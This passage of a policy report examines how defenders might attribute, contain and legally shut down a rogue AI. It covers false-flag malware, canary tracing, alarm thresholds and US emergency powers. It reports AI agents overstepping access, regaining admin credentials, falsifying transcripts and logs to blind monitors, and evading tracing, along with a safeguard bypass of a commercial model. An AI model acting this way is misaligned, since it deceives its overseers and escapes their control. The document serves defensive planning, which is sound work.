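Defenders' first answer may rest on evidence that the attackers planted. In February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Within days, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, research teams had found features that they associated with hackers working for China, Russia and North Korea. Talos, Cisco's security research group, pointed out that such similarities can arise when unrelated attackers take code from the same source, though some attackers also copy another group's features to mislead analysts.

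The best clue implicated Lazarus, a North Korean group. The malware's file-wiping component contained a "Rich header", which Microsoft's programming tools automatically add to a program to record the tools used to build it. The header was identical to one in a known Lazarus program, which suggested that the same people had built both.

Researchers at the security company Kaspersky reported on Securelist that the header did not match the program it came with. The header listed Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's tools. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and it had start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. The attackers must have copied the header from the Lazarus program. Kaspersky also found a second version of the malware, apparently built just after the attack, with a header that looked genuine. The attackers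 were probably in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

Kaspersky noticed the matching headers on February 13 but did not blame Lazarus because the match seemed too good to be true. By the end of the month, unnamed US intelligence sources had blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Spies* (2018). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced an indictment dated October 15, 2020, about 32 months after the attack. The indictment alleges that the hackers wrote their code to look like the work of Lazarus, according to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy.

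A government prepared to rely on its intelligence agencies could therefore have had an answer in under three weeks, while one that acted in the first few days might have blamed the wrong country. But in three weeks, a population of AI copies that doubled weekly would grow eightfold, and one that doubled daily would grow about two-million-fold if it could find enough machines.

AI may also make this kind of forgery easier. Analysts often recognise hacking groups by their habitual techniques. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 imitate five groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. They wrote each agent's instructions from the group's entry in a public catalogue of techniques. The agents then attacked simulated networks defended by other AI agents.

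All ten attacks on a business network succeeded, and all ten on a military network failed or ended in stalemate. In the successful attacks, 55% to 80% of the agents' techniques appeared in the catalogue entry for the group they were imitating. That overlap would not be enough to fool an experienced analyst, who would also examine the code and infrastructure behind an attack. Several of the researchers also work for Alias Robotics, a company that supplies AI for cybersecurity.

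In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents also used the defenders' management software to send commands, which none of the catalogue entries had suggested. Shared habits like this could help defenders recognise an AI attacker even when its imitation hides who sent it.

In RAND's scenario, a rogue AI that convincingly imitated a Chinese group would be especially damaging, because the planted evidence could provoke a confrontation between the two governments that most needed to cooperate against the AI.

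### People mistaken for autonomous agents

Observers can also attribute human actions to an AI. Moltbook, an online forum that opened in January 2026, was supposed to admit only AI agents. Its agents appeared to found a religion and wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete, and the story spread worldwide. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers at Wiz found roughly 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. It also reports that the news site 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent.

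Li then tried to separate autonomous agents from those that people were prompting. The software behind the agents woke them on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person could tell an agent to post at any moment. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

An agent that posts at gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2. One with gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12 and 3.7 hours has the same average gap, but its CoV is above 1. Li classified accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

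Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral episodes and found that none had clearly begun with an autonomous agent.

A 44-hour shutdown of the site provided a partial check of the method, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is what one would expect if the people who were actively steering their agents noticed the outage first. However, timing had no significant association with the content of the posts or the details of the owners, so the percentages depend heavily on one signal. The method also requires a known schedule, which a rogue AI might not follow.

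Outsiders can direct agents as well. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how security researchers used Moltbook's ordinary features to trigger more than 1,000 agents across more than 70 countries in under a week. The researchers asked the agents only to send back a harmless signal, but an attacker could have asked for something worse. The owner of an agent used in such an attack could then truthfully deny having ordered it.

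Anyone who took the manifestos at face value might have searched for escaped copies, when finding the account holders would have been more useful.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

When an AI really is acting, the evidence of whose it is is usually split between the victim and the company hosting the model. The victim sees the agent's actions but not the account behind them. The company sees the account and its requests to the model, but not what the agent does elsewhere. Chocron and colleagues propose linking the two sets of evidence with a canary, a marker that investigators plant where the agent will read it.

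Suppose an agent is harassing a company's support staff. An authorised investigator puts a made-up reference code in a reply. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the code appears in the provider's logs. The investigator then gives the provider the code and a narrow time window, and the provider looks up which account sent it. This worked almost perfectly in tests where the operator was not trying to evade detection.

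A malicious operator could filter out odd codes or reword the text before the model sees it. To counter this, the researchers build the marker into something the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of a web page's subject, layout and style. Removing the marker then makes the agent worse at the task.

The canary method works only if a provider hosts the model and keeps logs, so Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose operators run the model themselves. A copy running on hijacked computers could not be traced this way either, because it sends no requests to a provider. A canary might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner, but only if OpenAI had searched its internal test logs as well as its customers' logs.

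Stolen credentials can also lead investigators to an owner, but they may point to the wrong model. OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model found key material and forging code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, points out that a rogue agent has a lineage, though no ideology or associates to investigate. Some laboratory built it, somebody trained or adapted it, and somebody deployed it. Investigators can trace this history early on, but tracing it becomes harder as the agent acquires its own infrastructure. The best time to find the owner is therefore early, when force also works best.

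### Containment before attribution

Defenders can act before they have answered all four questions. Hugging Face closed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials before it knew whose model had attacked it. In its disclosure, the company suggested that the attacker was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses were wrong, but the containment still worked.

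Defenders can often respond before they know whether the intruder is a person or an AI, since replacing a password locks out both. They do need to know before deciding whether they have finished, because an AI's stored weights could start running again.

Defenders can usually also wait to find out whether anyone is directing the AI. Disconnecting a machine stops the copy on it, whether or not a government is behind the attack. A director who still has the weights can launch another attack, so disconnection may help only temporarily, but defenders don't need to retaliate in the first few hours.

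Identifying the owner is harder to put off. A victim can expel agents from its own systems without knowing whose they are, but stopping them at the source takes the owner's help. Six days after Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, agents were still attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Even if the copies have moved beyond the developer's reach, the developer could still tell responders what hardware the model needs and how it tends to behave.

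To contain a rogue AI, defenders have to know which machines to isolate. The machines that a victim can see may only be relays. In the July attack, agents sent some of their traffic through an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, while the models ran at OpenAI. Disconnecting that application would have closed one route but stopped none of the agents. Defenders who cannot locate the copies can still protect individual victims, but they would need a broad cutoff to stop the copies, and even that might miss some.

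## How sure must defenders be before they act?

How much evidence defenders need before they order a broad cutoff, or any milder response, depends on how much harm the response would cause and how much it would prevent. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such decisions, and it needs only one change to apply to a rogue AI.

### The action threshold

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) explains the forecasters' rule with Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help the boy, a response costs $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs the village $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10%, even though as many as 90% of his alarms could then be false.

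This assumes that the villagers always save the sheep. A response to a rogue AI might prevent only part of the damage, so the formula needs another term. Let p be the probability that the threat is real and L the loss to expect if it is real and nobody responds. Let C be the cost of the response, which defenders pay whether or not the threat is real, and e the share of L that the response prevents. Doing nothing costs pL on average, and responding costs C + p(1 − e)L. Responding is cheaper when

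p > C / (eL)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. The invented figures below show how much the threshold can differ between two responses.

| | Broad cutoff | Narrow response |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if nobody responds, L | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Cost of the response, C | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Share of the loss prevented, e | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Action threshold, C/(eL) | 2% | About 0.003% |

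The narrow response costs a thousandth as much as the full-force response and is more than half as effective, so defenders should use it at a probability of a rogue AI 600 times lower than the full-force response requires.

The 2% figure compares the broad cutoff with doing nothing. The cutoff costs $9.99 billion more than the narrow response and prevents another fifth of the loss, or $200 billion. If defenders could use either, the cutoff is the better choice only when p is above about 5%.

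### What a single alarm is worth

Suppose that defenders monitor 1,000 sites, such as data centres, and that a real event happens once in a million site-days (a site-day is one site watched for one day). Their detector catches 99% of real events and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 site-days. A year has 365,000 site-days, so the defenders get about 365 false alarms a year and one real event in nearly three years. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real is

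p = (0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

or 0.1%. This surprises most people, because the detector sounds very accurate. Forgetting how rare the real events are is called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same reasoning to software that looks for human intruders. The example was a small network with a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten entries. Even if the software flagged all 20 of those entries, only about two thirds of its alarms would be real if it also flagged one in every 100,000 harmless entries. If it flagged one in every 1,000 harmless entries, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

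In the invented case, an alarm with a 0.1% chance of being real is at about 30 times the threshold for the narrow response and about one-twentieth of the threshold for the broad cutoff. Using the narrow response at every alarm would cost about $3.65 billion a year and prevent an average of $108 billion in losses. Using the broad cutoff at every alarm would cost $3.65 trillion a year and prevent about $180 billion in losses.

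### A second alarm

If a second, equally accurate detector that uses separate evidence also gives an alarm, the probability of a real event rises to about 50%. The two detectors would give false alarms together only once in a million site-days, which is how often a real event happens. Two such alarms would easily justify the broad cutoff, but the defenders would have to wait for the second one.

The calculation works only if the detectors make their mistakes independently. If both read the same activity logs and the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, a second alarm would raise the probability only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

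A rogue AI that falsifies logs also makes the absence of an alert less reassuring. If the second detector's logs were intact, the absence of an alert from it would make a real event about a hundred times less likely. If the AI had removed the evidence from those logs in half of all real events, the absence of an alert would only halve the probability. This is a practical worry because, in the July incident, agents falsified some of their own transcripts and obtained credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Defenders need sources of evidence that an AI could not easily alter together, perhaps a building's electricity meter and traffic records kept by an outside network carrier.

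### The false missile alarm of November 1979

Independent evidence showed in under six minutes that a missile alarm was false. On November 9, 1979, displays at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. A simulated attack meant for testing had entered the live warning system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what happened next in a memo to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979).

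The warning satellites and radars sent their data directly to other command centres as well as to NORAD. Within a minute, officers at those centres noticed that the satellites had detected no launches and the radars no missiles, although both were working normally. An emergency conference concluded that the attack was not real, and nobody raised the alert level of US nuclear forces.

The military did take some milder steps. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. These were narrow responses in the sense used here, since they did little harm and the aircraft could turn round and land.

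Low tension between the two countries also helped, because it made people sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. They were right to start from the assumption that an attack was unlikely. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argues that the same alarm could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Brown thought the episode showed that the system worked, but he was the official responsible for it. In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip produced two more false warnings, and bomber crews had started their engines by the time commanders saw that the sensors showed no sign of an attack and called off the alert.

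The check in 1979 took only six minutes, but even that might have been too slow. The National Security Archive says that one 1960s radar system gave three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines off the North American coast. If submarines that close had attacked, the check could have used up nearly all of the warning.

### Waiting or acting

Officials who order hurricane evacuations face the same problem over days instead of minutes. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, point out that the forecasters' simple rule ignores the value of waiting for a better forecast. But evacuations take time, so officials cannot wait until they are sure. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* estimates that if officials accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations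 will be false alarms.

Defenders can wait more safely if they need less time to prepare. In *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, Regnier (2020) found that when evacuation decisions must be made 48 to 72 hours ahead, each six-hour cut in lead time can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%. For ordinary hacking, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal, which is expensive, or ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless.

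A hurricane doesn't get stronger because officials wait, but a replicating AI may. Take the broad cutoff again, and suppose that an independent second detector needs a day to report. Cutting at once gains peL − C on average. Defenders who wait will act only if the second alarm comes, and by then the cutoff will prevent a smaller share of the loss, e′. Waiting therefore gains

0.99p × e′L − C × (0.99p + 0.001(1 − p))

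The bracket is the probability that the second detector gives an alarm, rightly or wrongly. The table shows when cutting at once is better.

| Share of the loss prevented after a day's wait, e′ | Cut at once if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 3.8% |
| 0.05 | 2.2% |

The faster the cutoff loses its effect, the less sure defenders need to be before they act without waiting. But the probability they need never falls below the original 2%, however fast the AI spreads. So urgency alone cannot justify a broad cutoff when an alarm is 0.1% likely to be real.

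Medicine has the same pair of limits. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two probability thresholds set out by Pauker and Kassirer. A doctor should rule out a disease without another test if its probability is below the lower threshold, and treat it without waiting for a result if its probability is above the higher one. In the middle row of the table, the equivalent limits are about 0.004% and 3.8%. The probability after a single alarm falls between them, so defenders should wait for the second detector before ordering the broad cutoff.

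Defenders can still act in the meantime, because one alarm is enough to justify the narrow response. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing flagged activity is one example. But a narrow response may warn the AI. If the AI then scatters its copies, the broad cutoff will lose its effect faster.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The formula treats C as known, but a protective measure can go wrong and make C far larger than anyone planned. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent an update to its Falcon sensor, a program that watches Windows computers for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the update was a routine one meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

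CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a small mistake. The company had designed a type of detection rule that could check 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. The tests and the earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the sensor never tried to read it. One of the July 19 rules required a particular value. The sensor then tried to read a 21st input, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike's validation software had passed the rule because it was also written for 21 inputs. The company had not released the update in stages, which might have revealed the problem while it affected only a few machines.

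CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, Cybersecurity Dive reported, but this did not repair computers that had already crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. About 99% of CrowdStrike's sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the update.

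The affected computers were a small share of the total, but many belonged to companies that run critical services. The outage grounded planes, closed businesses and stopped markets (Gorelick, 2024). Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly, with at most 10% to 20% of that insured. The estimate does not include losses at smaller companies or outside the United States.

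This was a routine update, but an emergency order to block or delete something on millions of machines could fail in the same way, and defenders would have less time to test it. If the narrow response had a 1% chance of going wrong and costing another $5.4 billion, its expected cost would rise from $10 million to $64 million, and its action threshold from 0.003% to 0.02%. One alarm would still justify the response, but not if the chance of such a failure were much above 5%.

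CrowdStrike now releases these updates to successively larger groups of machines and checks the results before moving on. Defenders could do the same with an emergency measure, which would protect them from their own mistakes but use up some of the time that early force is supposed to save.

### Alarms that people stop believing

A team that gets 365 false alarms a year may stop taking them seriously. Axelsson believed that a low share of real alarms would quickly "teach" a security officer to ignore all of them, even an officer with enough time to investigate each one. Axelsson did not measure this effect, but nuclear warnings raised similar worries. After the 1979 alarm, the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that there was a disturbing "complacency" about handling them. People can easily let activity continue when an alarm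 has an ordinary explanation, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on June 27 after tracing an alert to a hacking test.

Roulston and Smith put this effect into their model. They assume that the share of people who obey warnings, q, depends on w, the probability above which forecasters issue one:

q = w^λ

Here λ measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. If λ is zero, everybody always obeys. The larger λ is, the faster obedience falls as warnings become more frequent.

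Suppose that protection costs 1% of the possible loss. Under the simple rule, forecasters would warn people whenever the probability is above 1%, but with λ = 0.2 only about 40% of people would obey. Roulston and Smith found that the best threshold in this case is about 30%, at which 79% would obey and the average cost would fall by more than half. The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. The simple rule could not explain a threshold that high, but the public's impatience with false alarms might.

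The saving is that large only when confident forecasts are fairly common and people are moderately tolerant. If confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant, raising the threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain warnings and hardly ever get one. Rogue AI is probably closer to the second case. A stricter threshold for ordering cutoffs would prevent some pointless ones but would barely make the detectors more useful.

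An adversary could also set off false alarms on purpose. Axelsson mentions an old piece of security lore that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during the working day, when the guards are used to false alarms and pay less attention. A rogue AI could create the same conditions by triggering many harmless alerts before it did anything serious. In the invented case, raising false alarms from one a day to 30 would reduce the probability that any given alarm was real to about 0.003%. Even the narrow response would then barely be worth its cost, and using it for every alarm would cost $300 million a day.

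The opposite tactic is to fake evidence convincing enough that defenders order a broad cutoff and do $10 billion of damage to their own side. The less sure defenders need to be before they act, the less convincing the fake has to be. A hostile government or criminal group could try this without having a rogue AI.

### If the loss could be human extinction

The calculations so far use $1 trillion for L. People who think a rogue AI could end humanity would consider this far too low. The action threshold falls in proportion as L rises, so raising L a thousandfold, to $1 quadrillion, lowers the threshold for the broad cutoff from 2% to 0.002%. The probability that a single alarm is real would then be 50 times the threshold.

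Some mathematical work supports accepting more false alarms when the worst outcomes matter most. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) compares warning systems that minimise the average loss with systems that minimise the size of unusually large losses. In one example, the system that minimised the average loss gave false alarms on 8% of days without an event, while the one that minimised extreme losses gave them on 23%.

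Defenders get one false alarm every day, so if they followed the formula with L at $1 quadrillion, they would order a broad cutoff every day. That result is a reason to question the inputs, each of which is open to doubt.

The share e is probably smallest when L is largest. An AI that could cause extinction would be very capable, and if it had already spread widely, a cutoff would miss much of it. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI would probably keep spreading after a partial shutdown of the world's networks, and that a sophisticated one might be on consumer devices that authorities cannot easily reach. If e is 0.0005 instead of 0.5, the threshold for the broad cutoff returns to 2%, even with L at $1 quadrillion. This objection is weaker during the self-exfiltration window, when a capable AI still has few places to hide.

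The probability p depends on a base rate that nobody has measured. If real events happen once in 10,000 site-days instead of once in a million, a single alarm is 9% likely to be real, which justifies the broad cutoff even with L at $1 trillion. If they happen once in 100 million site-days, the probability is 0.001%, which is too low to justify the cutoff even with L at $1 quadrillion. Defenders have little evidence for choosing between these base rates, and when L is very large, the decision depends on differences between tiny probabilities that they cannot estimate.

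Stephenson also found that as events become vanishingly rare, warnings reduce the average loss only if forecasters issue them much less often than the events occur. The proof assumes that L has an upper limit. Someone who regards extinction as an unlimited loss can reject that assumption, but would then have to act on any alarm that had any chance of being right. A broad cutoff might also have a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, for example by disabling computers that defenders need. C would then be unlimited too, and the formula would give no answer.

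Repeated false cutoffs would also make people less willing to carry out the next one. In the invented case, about 1,000 false alarms come before each real event. If each false cutoff led just one in 200 of the operators still cooperating to refuse the next order, fewer than 1% would still be cooperating when the real event came. Extinction allows no second chance, but that matters only if the present alarm is real, and 999 times out of 1,000 it isn't. When evidence is weak, a very large L is a good reason to take measures that do little harm if the alarm is false, but a poor reason to order a broad cutoff at every alarm.

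Gruetzemacher suggests a more restrained rule, under which authorities would use a class of containment only once the damage from the incident was about as large as the damage the containment would do. This rule leaves out the probability that the threat is real (p) and the share of the loss that the cutoff would prevent (e). If p is 10% and e is 50%, the possible loss should be at least 20 times the damage the cutoff would do. Gruetzemacher also considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the most damaging shutdowns because of false positives. Triggers with extreme thresholds might be an exception if the AI had already compromised people's ability to respond.

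## Who in the United States could order a shutdown?

Defenders who are sure enough to act may still need someone with the authority to order the response. A developer that wants to stop an AI running on the developer's own computers doesn't need an order. OpenAI did not need permission to shut down its research models in July 2026, and its delays were practical rather than legal. The law matters when the developer refuses to act or no longer can.

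Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI quickly enough. They give four reasons why officials might want to do so after milder steps on the escalation ladder had failed. Commercial or legal concerns may make the developer unwilling to act, or it may be unable to because the AI is acting autonomously. The AI may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may not agree quickly enough that anyone has lost control. A government order can make an unwilling developer act, but it can't give a developer control it doesn't have, and officials who disagree about the danger are unlikely to issue one.

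### Compelling a known company

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two AI models within hours, though neither had gone rogue. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, and both share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for cyberdefence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*), and the government's order followed within about a day.

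The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

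The two sides disagree about whether the order was necessary. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) reports both this claim and Anthropic's account, which was that a tester had found a narrow technique that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities the government already knew about. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every other model the company tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government's one recent use of rapid compulsion was close to a false alarm.

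Customers around the world lost both models for 18 days. One customer, Legion LegalTech, told a court that the loss was threatening its survival. The think tank CEPA argued that the order had hurt the people who defend computers against attack. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

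Commerce could move this fast because it used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies immediately, with no public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department, called the use against Anthropic unprecedented.

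The main legal question is whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the user sees only a reply. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and had said that "potential access" to a technology is not a release of it. The government could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its replies to a vast number of questions. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because experts can also laboriously reverse-engineer ordinary software from its machine-readable form, yet the rule about releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts that form. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a few countries, such as Russia and China, to justify restricting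 every foreign national.

Legion sued on June 23, arguing that no statute authorised the order. It invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any executive decision of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February, and Rasser writes that the doctrine was central to that decision. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. The order's legality was doubtful, but it took effect in hours and achieved its purpose before the question was settled.

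The letter is encouraging for anyone who wants fast action against a company, but the same approach would not work on copies that nobody controls. It threatened a company with penalties, and the company's staff carried out its instructions. Copies on hijacked machines have no staff to obey a letter and no licence to lose. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes a similar point about models whose developers publish the weights, because those developers also lose control of what happens next.

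Even at Anthropic, the order restricted who could use the models but did not require the company to shut them down. Anthropic could have kept both running for its American employees. If one of the models had been misbehaving inside Anthropic's own network, as OpenAI's agents did a month later, an export control would have been the wrong tool for stopping it.

### When the developer has no control

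Colgan and colleagues describe a case where a letter to the developer would achieve nothing. A medium-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies keep their servers. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so no complete list of its access exists. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the people trying to stop it.

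The developer's licence sets out what the firm may build and sell, but gives it no control over the finished agent or the machines that run it. The firm could shut the agent down itself, but the agent has been feeding it false logs, so its monitoring shows nothing wrong. That leaves the data centre operator, which has a contract with a paying customer and may have had a phone call from a worried official.

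If the private companies will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. Federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if the applicant shows that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. But somebody first has to assemble the evidence, find a law that the target is breaking and work out which building to name. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard* (2026) notes in its account of the white paper that the agent may have copied itself elsewhere by the time a court order comes. Officials would then need another order for the new location.

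The white paper calls cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop". Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to do so could fail, including backup power at the site and the difficulty of finding the agent at all. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so the sites that could host the agent are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it.

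Even if everyone knew which data centre the AI was running in, legal and institutional problems would remain. Heatmap reports that the rules for the grid do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site, and were not designed for a case where something inside one building endangers people thousands of miles away. States generally regulate the local utility that supplies a data centre, while the federal government regulates interstate transmission and would probably have the intelligence about the AI. The official who knows most about the threat may therefore have no authority over the company that can cut the power.

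### Emergency powers that might apply

Congress wrote several emergency powers that officials might try to use instead. It had other emergencies in mind for all of them.

| Power | Who may use it, and on what finding | Against whom | Speed | Closest use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 706 | The President, after proclaiming a state or threat of war (for wired networks) | Owners of communications facilities | Immediate after the proclamation | Control of radio in the Second World War |
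| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The President, after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad | People and companies under US jurisdiction, in dealings that involve foreign interests | Immediate | Restrictions on TikTok in 2020, which courts blocked |
| Defense Production Act | The President, on finding that national defence needs it | Companies that supply goods, services or facilities | Immediate on paper, slower in practice | Orders for ventilators in 2020 |
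| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | The Energy Secretary, on finding an electricity emergency | Utilities, generators and grid operators | Immediate, without notice or a hearing | Orders about data centres' backup power in 2026 |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | The Energy Secretary, after the President identifies a grid security emergency in writing | Owners, users and operators of critical electric infrastructure | Immediate, for up to 15 days at a time | None known |
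| Remote search warrant | A federal judge, at investigators' request, on probable cause of a crime | Computers that the warrant describes | Hours to grant, often weeks to prepare | Removal of malware from hundreds of email servers in 2021 |

Section 706 lets the President close communications facilities outright, so it sounds like the strongest of these powers. For radio, the President only has to proclaim a national emergency. For wired networks, which carry nearly all of a data centre's traffic, the President has to proclaim a war or the threat of one. That might be reasonable if a foreign government were directing the AI, but it is hard to see how it would apply if nobody were. The President would therefore have to establish who was behind the AI first or stretch the meaning of "war". The section also fits network carriers much better than it fits a single data centre, so it would more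 naturally be used for a broad cutoff.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis of most US sanctions. It applies only to threats that come wholly or largely from outside the United States, so it might not cover an American model on American hardware until the model started using machines abroad. The Act also exempts "informational materials", which is partly why judges blocked the TikTok restrictions. Harvard Law Review considers the Act an even shakier basis than export law for the order against Anthropic, although sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

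Sanctions also pose a practical difficulty. They forbid people to deal with a target, so they work only on people who know they are dealing with it. In the white paper's scenario, the data centre believes it is serving a verified customer. IEEPA might help more with freezing accounts that investigators had already linked to a rogue AI, if foreigners had an interest in them.

The Defense Production Act lets the President put the government's orders ahead of a company's other customers and allocate materials, services and facilities. It is usually used to get companies to make something. A creative lawyer might argue that the government could claim a data centre's whole capacity for national defence to push the agent out. No president has tried this, and a judge might well see it as a disguised shutdown order. The government could more plausibly use the Act to get defenders the hardware and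 specialists they need. The Act also lets the government demand information. The Biden administration used this power in a 2023 order that made developers report large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Emergency electricity orders look more promising at first, because the Energy Department has recently used them on data centres. The Energy Secretary issued one during Winter Storm Fern (Fortune, 2026). During a heatwave in July, the department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that residents could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An October order lets a distributor direct large customers to backup power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

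These orders show that officials can get a data centre off the grid quickly, but the computers keep running on backup power. Section 202(c) authorises the Energy Secretary to require connections, generation and delivery of electricity. It would be a considerable stretch to read it as authority to keep a building without electricity when there is no shortage.

Section 215A comes closer because it covers malicious electronic attacks that could disrupt systems the grid depends on, which might include an AI breaking into utilities. However, the emergency measures must protect or restore the grid's reliability, so the section probably would not cover an AI that attacked only hospitals. A court might also have to decide whether software that nobody directs can commit a "malicious act".

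Warrants are the only power on the list that the authorities have already used to remove hostile software from other people's computers. Since 2016, a federal judge has been able to authorise remote searches of computers whose location someone has hidden by technical means, or of damaged computers in at least five judicial districts. In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete backdoors, without first asking the owners, from hundreds of US computers running Microsoft Exchange email software. It could probably delete copies of a rogue AI in the same way if it could find and reach them.

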